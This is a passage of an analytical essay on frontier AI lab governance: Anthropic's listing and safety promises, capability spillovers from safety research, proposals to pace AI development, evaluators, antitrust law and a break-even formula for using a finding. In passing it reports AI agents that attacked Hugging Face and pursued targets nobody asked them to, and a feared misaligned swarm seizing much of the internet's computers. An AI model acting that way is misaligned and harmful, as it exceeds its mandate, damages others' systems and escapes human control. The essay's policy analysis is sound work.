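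The change fits a longer drift in OpenAI's language. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. Dropping the word proves little about what engineers do, but it removes language that critics could have quoted back to the company.

### Votes, shares and a promise on listing day

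Anthropic now has to keep its promises as a public company. On 26 October it sent the regulator its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public. The shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the first day's rise took the company's value to about $2 trillion.

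Outside shareholders have very little formal power. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's leaders therefore couldn't blame a failure to pause on being outvoted by outside shareholders.

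The founders face a much weaker check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust, which he regards as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Many employees own shares, which gives them a financial interest in growth. In practice, the promises depend on what the seven founders want, at least until enough of them leave.

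Investors can also apply pressure without votes. Amodei once wrote to staff about accepting money from Gulf states, saying that the prospect of further investment could give investors a kind of soft power. He thought the company should take what money it could get without conditions and then refuse to give in to pressure. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other technology companies invested another $26 billion alongside the listing, and several of the six sell the chips or computing that Anthropic needs to grow.

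Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of whether it could afford to stop. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's own proceeds from the offering at about $79 billion.

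Anthropic has roughly three times the money it owes suppliers in the next year, before counting revenue. It could pause training for several months and keep selling its existing models. But its total commitments are about 13 times its annual revenue, and it can meet them only if it keeps growing very fast. A company that had kept the 2023 promise about plans and finances would have had to ask whether contracts this large were compatible with a long pause.

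On the day of the listing, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", take as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe and under human control, and "not bend to either business or political pressure". He also said that staff would need to spend even more of their effort on checking safety. Taken literally, the promise is stronger than version 3.0 of the RSP, because it has no exception for when a competitor carries on.

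Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reports that the business plan relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The filing lists among the risks to investors that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The 2023 policy treated that situation as a reason to stop.

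Amodei's statement sets no threshold and names nobody who could overrule him, so an outsider would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken it. The listing adds a new check, because investors can sue a public company that misleads them. That should make Anthropic less likely to claim precautions it hasn't taken, but the company can still change its policy if it tells shareholders.

### Which promises have held when they were expensive?

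The promise to keep capabilities research secret has probably held best. Anthropic has generally kept such work to itself, and OpenAI predicted in its Charter that it would publish less over time. But secrecy protects a company's products as well as the public, so keeping this promise is no evidence of how a lab behaves when safety and profit conflict.

The ASL-3 safeguards are the clearest case of a published rule making a company do something it might otherwise have done later or less thoroughly. They cost money but did not stop Anthropic from selling its best model. Keeping OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its computing power would have cost a great deal, and the team meant to receive it never received close to that amount. Anthropic has not promised any specific share of its revenue to safety.

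The labs' largest sacrifices did not come from promises. No published commitment required Anthropic to hold Claude back in 2022, and accidents prompted most of the pauses of 2026. The people who run these companies evidently will give something up when they are worried enough. But there is no known case of a lab's leaders keeping a promise at great sacrifice when they wanted to go ahead. Such a case could have happened in private, since the public would not hear about a product that a lab never built.

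A lab that wants outsiders to believe the case for using spillovers could start by making its promises harder to rewrite. It could, for example, promise to give a year's notice before weakening any safety rule, and to apply the weaker rule only to models it has not begun training. Under that promise, Anthropic could still have replaced its pause clause in February 2026, but the old clause would have applied until February 2027. It could not have narrowed its security standard a week before releasing Claude Opus 4. A lab could also revoke the notice rule, so the rule should cover changes to itself, and any exception should require approval from a body that the founders can't overrule.

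## What must a lab that declines to use them do instead, alone or by agreement?

A lab that leaves its spillovers unused asks for less trust than one that builds them into products, because it is already holding back. But it has to pay for its research another way, study strong models built by others, and keep its discoveries from rivals who would use them. Three organisations have tried parts of this since 2018, and none has shown that a safety programme can last this way. If developers agreed to hold back together, no single lab would bear the whole disadvantage. In November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits for the whole industry. As they stand, those proposals would still let labs use many spillovers, because they restrict powerful models and do little to restrict what a lab does with a finding.

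### What it takes to decline alone

The lab needs a rule for deciding which findings to shelve, based on what each finding does, since all the research was meant for safety. For example, it might shelve any method that gives the same performance with at least 10 per cent less computing power or labelled data, unless a reviewer outside the project decides that other developers need it for safety. The figure is arbitrary, but a saving of that size is easier to measure than a one-point gain on a test. The rule should stop applying to a method once a competitor publishes it, because shelving it would then slow nobody down.

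Shelving a method also does little good if staff describe it at a conference or take it to their next employer, so the lab has to limit who knows about each finding. That slows its own research, because colleagues who don't know about a method can't find its flaws or build on it.

Donations, government contracts, patient investors or an unrelated business could each support a lab without a leading product, though every funder has its own wishes. The amount needed depends on the research. A charity could have paid for the weak-teacher experiment of April 2026, which cost only about $18,000, but no ordinary charity could pay for a frontier training run.

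The lab can rent commercial models, download open ones or negotiate access with a developer. That would probably be enough for most safety research, since fewer than 3 per cent of the 477 papers counted required frontier capabilities or access. However, researchers can rarely inspect a rented model's internals or change its training, and the developer can end the arrangement. The rental fees also help pay for the developer's next model.

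### Three attempts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, took secrecy furthest. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep its research results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. MIRI worried that a clearer understanding of intelligence could help people build powerful AI before anybody could make it safe. Soares also thought his researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share. MIRI was funded mainly by donations and had no product that a discovery could improve.

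In late 2020, MIRI reported that its main undisclosed research had made too little progress. In early 2024, it moved its main effort to policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. No important capability gain is known to have leaked, but there may have been none to leak. Outsiders can't tell whether the nondisclosure policy stopped a dangerous idea from spreading or shielded weak ideas from criticism.

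Conjecture, a London start-up founded in 2022, published its policy on hazardous information that July. It classed projects as secret, private or public according to who could know about them, mainly to avoid speeding up AI capabilities. Conjecture had venture capital and tried to sell software, including a transcription tool, to support its research, so it was asking investors to back a company that might have to withhold its most valuable ideas. It later changed its research programme, and a former employee went on to run a campaign against superintelligence. There seems to be no public account of what the company shelved, so outsiders cannot judge the policy by its results.

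Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors provided about $1 billion that September and about $2 billion more in 2025. A lab can therefore raise billions of dollars without revenue, at least if a famous researcher runs it and the potential payoff is large enough.

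Sutskever's company avoids the market but still works on capabilities. Its founders planned to advance them as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so the company would use any capability gains from its safety research in its own models. In November 2025, Sutskever said he saw some merit in releasing powerful AI gradually so that people could see it. If he does so, the company will face the commercial pressure it was set up to avoid.

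### Is there any point in stopping alone?

Most objections to declining alone start from the premise that rivals will rediscover the methods a lab shelves. If rivals find each method three months after the lab does, shelving ten methods delays the frontier by about three months at most, not thirty, because the delays overlap. At any moment, rivals lack only what the lab found in the past three months. Automated researchers will probably shorten the delay.

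The delay could be much longer for a method that rivals aren't looking for. Habryka thought RLHF was such a case. But a lab seldom knows which kind of finding it has, so if it shelves everything, it will hold back a few findings that matter and give up many small gains for nothing.

Losing influence is a more serious drawback of declining. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the race to the top works better if the responsible company leads. He also admitted that leading accelerates the field, and that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, when that company is further back. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that racing on both safety and capabilities is a bad deal if even the most responsible company's standards are woefully inadequate.

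Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three things that make AI development safer: progress in safety methods, the ability to judge risks, and the ability to restrain capabilities when safety requires it. An organisation can work on all three without a frontier model. METR, for example, sells no models, yet Amodei relied on its investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face when he argued for a slowdown. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI let it in, and a lab that had quit the race could not require its former rivals to give it the same access.

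The last objection is that outsiders cannot tell whether a lab is refraining from using a finding. A lab could partly answer this by filing each finding it shelves with an outside assessor, who would compare those records with the code that trains the lab's models. The assessor could confirm that the lab had left a particular method out of a particular model, but not that it had filed every finding it shelved. A lab could start doing this now, without an agreement with rivals.

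### From a letter to a plan

A lab would have less reason to fear losing ground if its rivals held back too. One way to hold back is *pacing*, which is milder than a pause and means limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the back.

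On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a one-sentence statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow the automation of AI research if necessary, but some signatories wanted more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

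Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

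Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later systems. By 2026 he considered the models a rich source of evidence, and believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning shares a premise with the argument for frontier access, that safety research needs capable models, but it also gives a lab that already has such models a reason to slow down.

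His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

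Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". On the other two steps, the companies had agreed to an aim but had not set a number. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out.

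### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, supplied some numbers. It outlines a law with five elements. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to him, gives a detailed summary:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or sale if the risk was unacceptable.
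- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- For a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Safety, security and alignment work would probably get narrow exceptions.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without adequate safeguards, even if they posed no imminent danger.

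Anthropic also adopted a shorter waiting period of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Amodei called this an experiment. He argued that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor and gives people more time to study it.

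At the same time, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

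Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how inadequate he found the 14 days. He made what he considered an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude separate a take-off in self-improvement from the critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of the "year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain.

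Even those totals are too high, because the lab's researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. The lab loses only the difference between the old model's help and the new one's. If the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as people working alone and the new one makes it twice as fast, the lab would lose about a day and a half of progress over 14 days. It would lose more if the new model were a much bigger improvement, which is also when the danger is greatest. For ordinary upgrades, the wait mainly gives people time to examine the new model.

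### OpenAI's alternative

Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Reece said the difference is that Amodei worries about how fast AI improves, while OpenAI worries about how much smarter than people it gets. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity* and that it promised to publish its own figures.

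Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next words in a passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Lower perplexity is better. A model has a perplexity of 20 if it gives every correct word a probability of one in twenty, and 10 if that probability is one in ten.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI would leave the standards to an agreement among companies, while Amodei wants them in law.

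### Where embedded evaluators stand

Both plans need somebody to check them, and the labs have made the most progress on this part. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, and Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work. That month, according to The Straits Times, METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The finding supported Amodei's case for a speed limit, so it doesn't show what happens when an evaluator reports something the company would rather keep quiet.

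The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It adds that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. The article is a polemic, but the worry is reasonable, because a firm earning $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason to keep that client happy. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though friendships and shared funders can also make evaluators lenient.

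Amodei's proposed law would help, since it would let evaluators come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The law should also settle who pays them and who can dismiss them. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. According to Amodei, it recommends similar outside checks, but it is voluntary.

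### Would an agreement cover spillovers?

Anthropic's 14-day rule has the same gap as its 2023 research categories. It restricts research "aimed at" improving capabilities, but spillovers come from research aimed at something else. Anthropic could put a new model to work on alignment the day it finishes training. If that work produced a cheaper training method, the quoted commitment would not stop Anthropic from using it in the next model.

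The agents in the April experiment reached their best score in five days, and in the later study Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to find data that might make safety training far cheaper. A lab could run five searches of that length, one after another, during the 14-day wait. Under the proposed law, it could keep running them for 60 to 90 days if the exception for safety work covered research as well as testing.

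*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter design. The developer would send an auditor a *hash* of each new version of a model, a short code computed from its exact contents that would no longer match if the developer changed anything. For a fixed period afterwards, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, staff could use that version only for safety testing. This is easier to check than a rule about researchers' aims, because an auditor can look at who used the model and when. Read strictly, the rule would also stop staff from using the new model for safety research on other systems until the period ended.

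| Proposal | What it restricts | Would it catch a spillover? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a new frontier model for research aimed at capabilities | No, if the research was aimed at safety |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Using a much more capable model to improve later ones | It depends on the wording of the safety exception |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training or deploying a model too capable for its safeguards | Yes, once tests of a model show the gain |
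| OpenAI's thresholds | Passing a capability level without sufficient safeguards | Only in part, if perplexity carries most of the weight |
| annawang's wait | Any internal use of a new model except safety testing | It would delay those that the new model finds |

Capability thresholds work best because a regulator can test the finished model without knowing where its abilities came from. The choice of test matters, though. RLHF, the best-known spillover from safety research, need not make a model better at predicting text, so it might have left OpenAI's preferred measure unchanged. Weak-teacher methods need not improve text prediction either, since they draw out knowledge that a model already has.

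A cap on computing power would be worse still, because it would make every method that gets more out of the same computers more valuable, including methods from safety research. According to Hot Air, Amodei prefers blocking models to capping their computing power, and spillovers are another reason to agree with him.

An exception for safety research is hard to avoid, because without one a speed limit would slow the work it is meant to make time for. But a broad exception would tempt labs to relabel capabilities projects as safety research. A narrower one could let labs use a new model for safety research immediately but restrict how they use the findings. Staff would record each new method in a register. They could apply it straight away to make existing models safer, but could not use it to train a more capable model until a waiting period ended. Embedded evaluators could compare the register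 with the training code, as an assessor could for a lab that declined to use the gains on its own.

That would only delay a capability gain from safety research. None of the proposals would require a lab to give one up permanently, so people who think labs should leave such gains unused would still have to persuade each lab separately.

### What the law allows

A company can slow down by itself without breaking competition law, but rivals who agree to slow down risk breaking it. Under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition, a court might treat their agreement as a deal to limit output or slow innovation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. An agreement to shelve capability gains would look especially bad, since each company would be promising its competitors not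 to improve its product. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large car makers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled.

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for one (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Both may be right. Companies can probably share information about dangers, as US authorities have long allowed for cybersecurity, but an agreement on how fast to improve their models is legally riskier. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that consumers are already suing four AI companies over an alleged joint slowdown, and that they built their complaint from the companies' public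 statements.

Fear of such cases can also prevent harmless cooperation, which is why Lawfare has published calls for clearer protection. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other. This is an advantage of Amodei's second essay over his first.

### How Washington and Beijing responded

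The Trump administration has sent mixed signals. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, though he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. But the White House backed the voluntary accord and arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

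Some members of Congress consider pacing too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic's lobbying has also upset safety advocates. When the company's draft bill leaked in October, they said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

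China's public response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and vicious competition would disrupt global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". They had some reason to object, because Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chips going to China. According to an account quoted by Hot Air, China's own safety framework warns that AI is starting to accelerate its own improvement, yet 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a road map towards such self-improvement two days before the essay.

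A US law would not bind Chinese developers, and one of their models was reportedly less than a point behind GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. A spillover that American labs delayed could therefore appear first in a Chinese model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* still suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends using talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification methods. The two countries will never start if they wait for complete trust, but an agreement that neither can check would mostly restrain the more honest side.

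### Does the leader gain from a slowdown?

Many critics think Amodei is protecting Anthropic's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of the industry, had made a similar complaint in June, when the company first suggested a temporary slowdown. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, he called the suggestion "cost-free" rhetoric about an option Anthropic didn't plan to take. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

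A rule can help or hurt the leading lab, depending on its design. Suppose capabilities rise by one point a month and the leader is three points ahead. A law that halves everyone's pace would extend its lead from three months to six. Expensive audits would also favour big companies, because small ones have less revenue to pay for them. A capability threshold would instead help the other labs catch up, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait for adequate safeguards.

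The threshold therefore matters. Hot Air repeats a claim that a sample bill from Anthropic covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about 1 per cent of what today's frontier models use. California and New York set their limits ten times higher. If the claim is right, the bill would burden developers far behind the frontier, although Amodei says the rules he supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies.

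Anthropic's delays since September are some evidence of sincerity, because its rivals can use those weeks to catch up. Sceptics on social media answered that the company had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as a sacrifice. An evaluator with access to its plans from before the announcement could check whether they are right.

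## How can the benefit and the harm of one discovery be weighed?

None of the proposed agreements would specify what a lab should do with a particular finding, so each lab still has to weigh the benefit against the harm. A short calculation is enough, though the lab will have to guess most of the numbers. The answer depends mainly on how much a month of lead for a careful lab is worth compared with a month's delay for everyone, and on whether a rival would have found the same method, and less than one might expect on the size of the discovery.

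Suppose an automated safety researcher is looking for a way to train a model on unreliable labels and finds a method that makes training 1.1 times as compute-efficient. The lab can now train a model as good as its last one with about 9 per cent less computing power. This example and the probabilities that go with it are invented.

### How many months is the saving worth?

One way to convert the saving into time is to ask how long the field normally takes to make an equal improvement. If algorithms become *G* times as efficient every year, the gain in months is:

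g = 12 × ln(1.1) / ln(G)

This gives about 1.0 month if *G* is 3 and 0.6 if *G* is 6. Researchers disagree widely about *G*. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the computing power language models needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

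In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks onto a single scale. They estimated how much capability extra computing power adds and attributed the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Their central estimate was that algorithms improved by a factor of 6 a year, but the range was 1 to 50, largely because they could estimate the effect of computing power from only three families of models.

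| Estimate | *G* | Value of a 1.1-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, slowest progress in the interval | 1.8 | 1.9 months |
| 2024 study, central | 2.8 | 1.1 months |
| 2025 study, central | 6 | 0.6 months |
| 2025 study, fastest progress in the range | 50 | 0.3 months |

If *G* is 1, the bottom of the 2025 range, algorithms don't improve and the formula has no answer. The 2024 study also covers only a model's initial training, but many spillovers from safety research, including RLHF, improve the later stages.

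Even the figure of 1.1 may not hold at the frontier. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed past innovations from small language models to measure how much each contributed. Most had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the reduction seemed about the same for larger models as for smaller ones. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage over an older design that grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. A lab that measures a saving on a small model therefore has to repeat the test on larger ones before relying on the number.

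The frontier also moves by less than *g*, because developers spend more on computing every year as well as improving their algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Combining that growth with a *G* of 3 or 6 reduces the value of the saving to 14 or 11 days, respectively. The 0.6 months used below is therefore a high estimate.

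### The break-even test

Using the method reduces risk overall if:

V·g·d + F > H·g·q

- *g* is the number of months gained.
- *d* is the share of the gain that the lab still holds as a lead when a lead matters, for instance when it wants to slow down and work on safety.
- *q* is the share of the gain by which the whole frontier really arrives earlier than if the lab had shelved the method.
- *V* is the risk removed by each month of lead for the safer lab.
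- *H* is the risk added by each month that the frontier arrives earlier.
- *F* is the risk removed by the safety work that the gain pays for.

If the gain funds no safety work, *F* is zero and the test becomes V/H > q/d. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no rival would have found the method by the time it matters and, if none would have, a 40 per cent chance that the lab's secret has not leaked by then. Then *q* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so a month of lead has to remove more than 2.5 times as much risk as a month's earlier arrival adds.

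This version of the test no longer depends on the number of months. A lab therefore can't justify using a gain just because it is small, since a small gain also brings a small benefit.

The number of months matters again once the gain funds safety work. If *V* equals *H* and *g* is 0.6, the benefit of the lead is worth 0.12 months of delay and the harm is 0.30. The safety work has to make up the difference of 0.18 months, or about five and a half days. One forum commenter guessed that speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. If that guess is right, the lab's extra spending would have to speed up the whole field's safety research by about 1.8 months.

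The lab could also use the method to spend less on training. If it spends $1 billion a year on training, it can train equally good models for about $91 million less. At the $22 an hour that each agent cost in the April 2026 experiment, the saving would buy about 4 million hours of automated safety research. The frontier would not advance unless the method leaked. But if the lab uses the method to train a stronger model on its full budget, it saves nothing, and any extra money for safety has to come from the additional sales.

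### How long do secrets last, and who else finds them?

The evidence on *d* and *q* consists mostly of anecdotes about famous discoveries. According to Buck, OpenAI kept the technique behind o1 secret for about ten months. If secrets leaked at a steady rate and lasted ten months on average, 74 per cent would still be secret after three months, 30 per cent after a year and 9 per cent after two years. So *d* depends heavily on when the lead will matter. At that rate, a lab that expects the dangerous period to begin in two years would get almost no lead in that period from a discovery it makes today.

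Some useful ideas have gone unused for a long time. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post from the start-up Conjecture, gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. For a few years, hardly anyone knew about it outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon. The post claims that this delay drastically slowed progress. A commenter asked for evidence, but there doesn't seem to be any.

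ChatGPT is a similar case. In a January 2023 interview, excerpted in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had offered the underlying model to developers for about ten months before it built the chatbot, and that he had expected someone else to build one. However, a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had long forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots, so outsiders may have thought of building one but not been allowed to.

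The Chinchilla scaling laws are a contrary example. In 2024 Ho and colleagues calculated that the laws cut the computing power needed for frontier models by a factor of two to four, which is 8 to 15 months of ordinary progress at a *G* of 3. Yet staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the laws before DeepMind published them. They may have discovered them independently, which would lower both *q* and *d*, or heard about them through a leak, which would lower only *d*.

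The gaps between companies' models are also short. In late 2025 the ten most capable models, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of one another on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. The frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year, so this gap represents a little over four months of progress. But this is a gap in performance, and a rival can match a model's performance by using more computing power, without knowing how its developer trained it.

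Conjecture's post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that nobody could assume discoveries would be quickly rediscovered, because few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. This is a good objection to the view that somebody would soon have built RLHF anyway. It is weaker in 2026, when companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars and automated researchers can test ideas around the clock.

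Embedded evaluators could collect much better evidence. If one evaluation organisation had staff inside two labs, it could record when and how each lab found a given method, without telling either lab about the other's work. A few dozen such pairs of dates would be more useful than all the anecdotes above.

### How the answer changes

In the table, *F* is zero and the lab is level with or ahead of its rivals, unless a row lists different conditions. The last two columns show how large *V* must be as a multiple of *H*. Each column assumes a different response by the lab if it shelves the method and a rival then finds it.

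| Situation | *q* | *d* | Lab would adopt the method as soon as a rival did | Lab would keep it shelved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Fast diffusion: a 10% chance that the secret holds | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Likely rediscovery: a 10% chance that no rival finds it | 0.1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Internal use only: an 80% chance that the secret holds | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
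| Lab is behind the frontier | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Fast diffusion weakens the case for using the gain, because the frontier moves and the lab keeps almost none of the lead. If rivals are likely to rediscover the method, the benefit and the harm shrink in the same proportion, so a lab that could switch to the method as soon as a rival did would face the same threshold of 2.5. But the stakes would be only a fifth as large, so a modest amount of safety funding could determine whether using the gain is worthwhile.

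The popular argument that rivals will find the method anyway is strong mainly in the last column, where a rival uses the same method that the careful lab has chosen not to use. The careful lab then falls behind by the whole gain, which it would have avoided by using the method from the start. In practice, a lab would be somewhere between the two columns, because it would learn of a published method at once but might never learn of one that a rival kept secret.

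Internal use makes a leak less likely but brings in no revenue to pay for safety work. Using the method only on small research models doesn't advance the frontier, and *q* is close to zero, but training the lab's best internal model with it does advance the frontier, even though the public can't see it.

When a lab behind the frontier uses the method, the frontier moves only if the leader gets it too. This lowers the threshold, but *V* may be lower too. In the race models, a laggard that closes the gap can make the leader take more risks, in which case *V* is negative and only the safety funding can justify using the gain. One discovery would also achieve little, since a lab 0.2 points behind on the 2025 scale would need about a dozen savings of this size to catch up. For a lab that is ahead, *V* is large only if the lab will eventually use its lead for safety.

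### Would the total effect be under 1 per cent?

A much-discussed estimate suggests that labs needn't worry about the capability gains from their safety research. By this estimate, if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them cared about spillovers, they would speed up overall AI progress by less than 1 per cent. The estimate comes from the comments on Altman's interview. Its author is evidently Paul Christiano, since a reply credits him with the early work on human feedback and the same argument appears in his essay on RLHF.

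He reasoned that even 10 per cent more people working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3 per cent, because researchers get in one another's way and because computing power matters so much. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed anything up, so their effect should be smaller still. He called this a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case.

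The result depends on how much an hour of safety research advances capabilities compared with an hour of capabilities research. It is below 1 per cent only if that ratio is less than a third. The commenter who compared harm to capabilities with benefit to safety assumed a tenth, which would give 0.3 per cent. The same commenter thought that many people in AI safety would put the ratio at one, which would give the full 3 per cent.

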